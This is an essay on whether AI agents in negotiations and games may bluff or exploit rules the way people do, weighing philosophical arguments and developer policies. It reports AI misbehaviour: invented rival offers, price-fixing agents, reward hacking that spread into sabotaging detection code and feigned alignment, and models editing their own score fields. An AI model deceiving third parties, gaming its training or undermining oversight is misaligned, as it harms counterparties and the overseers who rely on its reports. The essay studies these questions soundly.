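Developers have to decide which tactics an agent should avoid before they can fix a scoring program or change a reward. One answer is that an agent should meet the same standard as a person in the same role. Under this standard, a poker agent may bluff because human players may, and Maya's agent may say whatever a decent friend could say while buying the coat for her. This position assumes that a tactic does the same harm whoever uses it, and that people shouldn't be at a disadvantage for using an agent.

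Supporters of a stricter standard can accept that a single bluff does the same harm whether a person or an AI agent makes it. They argue that an agent's circumstances are different because one model acts in millions of dealings, the people it deals with may not know what they are facing, and its conduct affects how far people trust other AI systems. Training it to use a tactic in one setting may also change how it behaves elsewhere.

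A looser standard might apply between machines. If two teams enter bots in a contest and agree to allow anything the software permits, the intimidation that Howe condemned in sport would have no victim, because bots have no composure to upset and the people who could lose have accepted the risk. This reasoning applies only if everyone who bears the losses has consented to them.

### The cost of restraint

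The main practical argument for holding AI agents to the same standard as people is that restraint harms the agent's principal and benefits less scrupulous rivals. Kim and colleagues give an example in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, which applies an existing trust-based account of lying to AI negotiators. A car dealer truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest price he can accept. The customer assumes he is exaggerating, as dealers usually do, and offers $26,000. He repeats that he can't go lower, and she leaves feeling slighted.

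The paper also uses an economic model called signal jamming. In a simplified version, an item is worth *v*, and the seller's agent claims that it is worth *v* + *d*, where *d* is the exaggeration. The buyer expects an exaggeration of *e* and subtracts it. She gives the result a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to other information *w*. Her estimate of the item's value is then

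*α*(*v* + *d* − *e*) + (1 − *α*)*w*

Each extra dollar of exaggeration raises the buyer's estimate by *α* dollars but may damage the seller's reputation. The agent gains by exaggerating more until the loss from another dollar of exaggeration would equal the gain. If buyers correctly expect that amount, *d* equals *e* and nobody is fooled. But buyers also subtract *e* from the claims of an honest agent, whose *d* is 0. If *e* is $100 and *α* is 0.5, the buyer undervalues the honest agent's item by $50.

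The disadvantage is probably smaller than this suggests, because an honest agent doesn't have to state its limit. The dealer could have asked for $34,000 and come down to $32,000 without saying anything about how low he could go. The customer would have had the concession she expected.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether dishonesty helps agents. In the haggling tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the better-informed agents made misleading claims and still got the worse deals. But in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiment, agents gained by breaking agreements until other agents began to retaliate. Restraint seems to be the greatest disadvantage where nobody punishes those who abandon it.

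### Whether a role can excuse a tactic

Even if giving up a tactic would be a large disadvantage, that wouldn't show that the tactic is permissible. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that a professional role can't normally make it acceptable to wrong someone. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later beheaded him for the revolutionaries. Applbaum imagines Sanson defending himself as a professional who does his job whoever is in power, and compares this defence with those that lawyers give.

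Applbaum argues that describing an act in a new way doesn't remove the old description. He is responding to the claim, sometimes made by lawyers, that what looks like deception is really advocacy. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something he knows to be false has deceived the jury, whatever his profession calls it. "Stealing" second base in baseball is different, because the runner takes nothing that belongs to anyone and the word is only a name for a move in the game.

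Applbaum allows that the rules of a game can permit some adversarial acts when the people affected are willing players in a fair arrangement that benefits them. Poker easily meets this test. Carr's comparison of business with poker fails it for people who never chose to play. Maya's agent also fails it when it invents a rival offer while dealing with a stranger who is selling a coat.

This is a good reply to the argument from cost, since the seller is still deceived even if a competing agent would have deceived her too. But it applies equally to human negotiators, so it doesn't support a stricter standard for AI. It suggests that parity should mean holding AI to the standard people ought to meet, which may be higher than the one they are held to in practice.

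The philosopher Joseph Heath is more sympathetic to competition. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), a collection of his work on business ethics, he asks why we let companies try to take each other's customers when deliberately harming a neighbour's livelihood would usually be wrong. He answers that competition moves prices towards the level at which supply meets demand, which benefits society as a whole. This justifies only the kinds of competition that produce that benefit, such as lowering prices and improving products, and not hiding defects, polluting, or agreeing with rivals to keep prices high.

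Heath thinks that companies must sometimes refrain from legal tactics, because the law is too blunt, and too expensive to enforce, to forbid every harmful one. His account fits several contests between agents. A low opening bid helps the two sides find a price. Exploiting a leak in a Kaggle competition may be within the rules, but it gives the sponsor a model that doesn't work, which defeats the purpose of the competition.

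His account also shows a weakness in the looser standard for machines. The agents that fixed prices in Anthropic's experiment all agreed to do so, but in a real market their customers would have paid more without being consulted. Consent between machines, or between their owners, is enough only when nobody else bears the loss. A bot tournament with its own prize money usually meets that condition, but an agreement between two purchasing agents working for large companies may not.

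### One model in millions of dealings

A popular model could invent rival offers every minute, while a person who invents them may do it a few dozen times in a lifetime. That difference in volume doesn't show that an agent's lie is worse than a person's. If agents handled ten million sales and invented an offer in 5% of them, the rate that Shah and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-nano, they would invent 500,000 offers. People handling the same sales would invent 300,000 if they lied at the 3% rate of the study's human negotiators. Both totals are large mainly because there are so many sales.

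A better version of the argument is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 human negotiators has an independent 10% chance of misjudging what is acceptable in a country, so that about 100 get it wrong. If one model with the same 10% chance replaces them all, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 negotiations are affected and a 90% chance that none are. If the model gets it wrong, a seller who has met one dishonest buyer can't switch to a more honest one. Anthropic similarly warns in Claude's constitution that consistent mistakes compound because copies of a model make highly correlated choices.

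An AI agent could easily apply one country's bargaining norms in another where they don't hold. Kim and colleagues think that lying about one's lowest price is permissible in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where negotiators may expect both sides to disclose their situation from the start. This is a broad generalisation, and they acknowledge that individuals vary. If it is even roughly right, a model trained on American haggling could wrong many Norwegians by lying about its lowest price, even if nobody intended it to.

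Scale also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a developer can change one model much faster than a profession can change its habits. Scale is therefore a reason for developers to test a tactic carefully and publish their policy before releasing the model, but it isn't by itself a reason to forbid every bluff.

### What the other side knows

A stronger argument for a stricter standard is that people may not know to doubt what a bot tells them. Experienced hagglers discount each other's claims, but Kim and colleagues point out that people may trust a negotiating bot on any subject, including price, though they don't measure how many do. A bot also gives none of the facial expressions or gestures that might warn a person to be careful.

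In the signal-jamming model, a buyer who thinks that software never exaggerates expects *e* to be zero. If *α* is 0.5, a $100 exaggeration raises her estimate by $50, but it would not fool an experienced buyer.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is a necessary first step. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing a bot off as a person online in order to deceive someone into a purchase. But disclosure alone may make things worse for people who believe that machines don't lie. They also need to know that the agent may misstate its negotiating limits. Few people would want their buying agent to disclose this, because the seller would then stop believing it.

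Differences in ability are harder to disclose. A seller may know that she is talking to an AI but not that it could estimate the lowest price she would accept by comparing her replies with thousands of earlier negotiations. As in Project Deal, a ban on bluffing would not remove this advantage, but a better agent of her own or a fixed price might help her.

People's ignorance of how AI agents behave is a better reason for a stricter standard in some settings than in others. It applies strongly to an agent that contacts strangers and hardly at all to one that plays professionals who have studied it, as Libratus's opponents did. It also weakens as people learn what agents do, provided they don't have to learn it by being deceived.

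### Trust as a shared good

When people discover that an agent has lied, they may believe other agents less, including honest ones. The user who gained from the lie keeps the whole gain, while everyone who relies on agents shares the loss, so no single user has much reason to keep their agent honest. In the signal-jamming model, each discovered exaggeration raises *e*, and honest agents lose *α* dollars for every extra dollar that buyers subtract.

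A developer is in a different position, because it bears more of the loss. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model as being in "an unusually repeated game", since it talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Diplomacy players who seldom lie because they will need their allies later are in a similar position. This motive is weaker for a developer that is small or expects to go out of business.

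But people can trust someone in one setting and not in another. Few people would distrust a doctor's diagnosis because she had bluffed them at poker. Someone who learned that a model bluffs in poker would probably still accept its advice on a tax form, but might not if the model had made up another buyer for her car. The damage to trust seems to depend on whether people expected the truth in the setting where the lie occurred, which is roughly the distinction the trust-based account already makes.

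More trust in AI agents isn't always better. A person should be somewhat sceptical of an agent that works for somebody else, even if it never lies, because it will choose which true things to mention. The shared good worth protecting is people's ability to tell when they can rely on an AI's word, and agents could protect it by making clear when they are playing a game.

### Whether exploits spread to other conduct

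The last argument for strictness is that agents that learn to exploit rules in one setting may misbehave in others. The main evidence comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models, choosing ones they knew had exploitable flaws. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that meant success, before any test could fail. As expected, the model learned to use such tricks.

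When the model began cheating regularly, it also scored worse on tests of other misconduct that nobody had trained it to commit. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

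The researchers then tried a method called inoculation prompting, in which they changed the training instructions to say that exploiting the tasks was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding it for forbidden exploits made it more like a character that cheats. When the instructions permitted the exploits, using them no longer implied bad character. Anthropic compares this with a party game in which friends lie to each other without thinking worse of each other afterwards.

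Other studies support parts of this account. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as satisfying the grading rules for a poem without writing a good one. One of them, GPT-4.1, then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including fantasies about becoming a dictator. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four kinds of flawed training task in which models learned to exploit the flaw without being told to cheat. In one, models that had to submit code in a structured file changed the field containing their score. The IBM work confirms that models readily learn exploits, but it doesn't show that the exploits spread to other tasks.

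The implications for bluffing are less certain, because MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their model to cheat on code, not to bluff. Their explanation suggests that training an agent to bluff in poker is fairly safe. Most human writing about poker treats bluffing as part of the game, so a model is unlikely to associate it with dishonesty elsewhere. Training an agent to make a profit in ordinary sales is riskier, because people condemn many of the lies that this training rewards. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' small model became less honest in negotiations after that kind of training, but they didn't test its honesty in other tasks.

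A developer could run that test fairly cheaply by training two copies of a model to bargain, saying nothing about deception to the first and telling the second, truthfully, that all sides had agreed to a bluffing game. The developer would then compare how honestly each copy answered medical questions, reported its own mistakes, and bargained with people who had not agreed to bluffing. If only the first copy became less honest outside the game, that would be good evidence that the label matters for bluffing too.

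Labels may also create a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this sort of broad misconduct behind contextual triggers, so that the model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when something in the situation resembles its training. An agent that has learned to deceive whenever it is in a game might also deceive when a user describes a real sale as a game, or when it wrongly concludes that a conversation is only a test. Developers would therefore have to test whether the agent can tell when deception is permitted, as well as how it behaves when it is and isn't permitted.

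*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, traces lying and cheating by AI agents to their training. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives. Further training then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Together, the two stages of training favour answers that influence the world over answers that are honest. A bargaining agent rewarded for its share of each deal would be an extreme case, because its whole task is to influence the other side.

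LawZero proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would honestly predict what agents will do and what their actions will cause, without being an agent. It could tell Maya how a seller would probably respond to a false limit, but it wouldn't try to get the coat. That would avoid the conflict between honesty and winning, but it also means the system couldn't replace an agent meant to compete for someone. It might still be useful for checking such an agent's messages before they go out.

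### Customs that protect insiders

A stricter standard would often require agents to respect unwritten norms, and these aren't always worth respecting. In August 2020, the baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr. hit a grand slam, worth four runs, when his team was already seven runs ahead. The pitcher had thrown three balls and no strikes, and by custom a batter with such a lead doesn't swing at the next pitch. The opposing manager complained, and a pitcher threw behind the next batter. Many players and fans defended Tatis, arguing that a batter's job is to try to hit the ball, so an agent looking for the accepted norm would have found two conflicting ones.

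Some customs also benefit the people who made them at the expense of others. In 1971, Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb needed a lawyer to check the title to a house they were buying in Virginia. The local bar association published a schedule of minimum fees, and the state bar had suggested that habitually charging less could be unethical. The couple wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the schedule. In 1975 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the arrangement was price fixing. An AI agent that followed the profession's standard of good conduct would have helped to overcharge its clients.

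The objection is a good argument against any rule that agents should simply follow custom. It doesn't show that they may ignore custom, because many unwritten norms protect people who would otherwise be easy to exploit, such as an injured footballer or a poker player who thinks he has heard a call. It helps to ask who would lose if the agent broke the norm. An agent that undercuts a customary minimum fee takes business from a competitor who has no right to the customer's money, while one that feigns an injury or a call harms someone who relied on the truth.

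The Tatis case is harder because the custom protects the losing side only from embarrassment. An agent could reasonably follow either view, and its team is the obvious one to decide which. The choice matters little, as in many disputes about etiquette.

### What an agent can do when unsure

An agent unsure whether a tactic is acceptable can ask whether the tactic would still work if the other side knew the agent was using it. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their principle is incompatible with being made public.

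Bluffing in poker still works when the opponent knows how often a player bluffs. If Anna tells Ben that a third of her pot-sized bets are bluffs, he still can't do better than call or fold at the right rate. A low opening offer also works when everyone knows that it is only an opening. But an invented rival offer stops working once the seller knows that the agent invents them, and a hidden command stops working once the other side's developer knows to block it.

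A tactic can pass the test and still spoil the contest, as Suárez's handball and Chappell's underarm ball did, since both worked in full view. The test also seems too strict for some harmless surprises, such as a trick play in football that works only once. It is best at identifying tactics that depend on abusing someone's trust, which are the ones an agent should be most reluctant to use without permission.

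An agent needs permission from the people who could lose by its gamesmanship. Asking only its own user isn't enough when others could lose, because the user has the most to gain. Maya can decide how much of her own money to risk, but only the seller can agree to a negotiation in which stated limits can't be relied on. In a tournament, the organiser can often decide for all the entrants, as long as it tells them.

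When the agent can't ask, it can usually stay honest without giving up much. It can say that it would rather not discuss its limit, make an offer, or say "I'd like to pay 900", which is true of nearly every buyer. It may get a slightly worse price this way than by lying, but if it was needlessly polite, it can bargain harder next time. If it lies to someone who turns out to have trusted it, it usually can't undo the deal. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells agents to minimise "expected irreversible costs" when a user's goals or values are unclear.

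### What the developers' documents allow

Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026 and describes it as explaining the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked rules and examples. The wording below comes from the Spec's October 2025 version. OpenAI has updated it twice since then, and in its summaries of those updates it mentions small edits but no change to the rules on lying or on the spirit of instructions.

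| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Games and role-play | Honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up isn't lying | A false statement is acceptable when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth |
| Honesty to third parties | Claude should not deceive them on a principal's behalf | The model should not mislead them unless someone with authority explicitly instructs it to |
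| Spirit of instructions | Claude should attend to underlying goals and unstated standards | The model should consider intent and context as well as literal wording |

Both documents would allow a poker agent to bluff with its bets, since a bet isn't an assertion. They are less clear about Diplomacy. A promise to support an ally's army looks like a sincere assertion, and it works only if the ally takes it as one. But all the players know that the game permits false promises, and neither document settles whether that knowledge makes such a promise acceptable. Both exceptions also refer to the user, but in a game the agent may be trying to mislead everyone except the user.

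They differ more over Maya's false claim that her limit is $900. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", and that wording doesn't seem to allow an exception for customary bluffs. If Claude follows it, Claude will meet a stricter standard than the rule for American lawyers, which generally doesn't treat such a claim as a statement of material fact.

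Under the Model Spec, honesty is a default that a user can change. The default "cannot be overridden implicitly", so telling the agent to get the best price doesn't override it, though telling the agent to say that $900 is the limit apparently does. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead others may still break its usage policies. Maya probably couldn't authorise an invented offer that amounted to fraud, because the rules that users can't override include some against breaking the law.

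OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reasonable concern about a company with so many users. OpenAI also keeps truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can change, so that any departure is visible. But Maya can see the departure and the seller can't, and on Applbaum's argument Maya's instruction can't excuse a wrong done to someone else, even if the chain of command establishes who is responsible for the lie.

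The Model Spec's rules on confidential information could also cause trouble in a negotiation. When a model can't answer without revealing something confidential, OpenAI prefers a refusal to a misleading omission, an omission to an outright lie, and a lie to revealing the secret. It never accepts a lie to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare, because they usually involve someone trying to trick the model into revealing its instructions. But negotiators normally probe for the other side's limit. If a shopping company explicitly marked its customers' price limits as confidential, a persistent seller might push the company's agent from refusing to answer to misleading by omission, and then to lying.

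Both documents define the spirit of instructions mainly by what the developer and user intended, which leaves a wider gap because a tournament's organiser is often neither. Under the Model Spec, a rulebook that an agent finds on a website has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The agent should still consider third parties' plausible preferences when it interprets its instructions, which would usually lead it to follow the rules. But if a user says "win", and the organiser's unwritten expectations forbid the easiest way of winning, the text doesn't specify how much weight those expectations carry.

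OpenAI and Anthropic give similar guidance for agents that suspect a situation isn't real. OpenAI wants them to treat their side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise. Anthropic warns Claude against "motivated reasoning in favor of cheating" and against concluding too readily that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. It adds that Claude may report that it can't do a task as specified. An agent that follows either company's guidance would therefore need better evidence than a suspicious-looking conversation before it treated a sale as a game.
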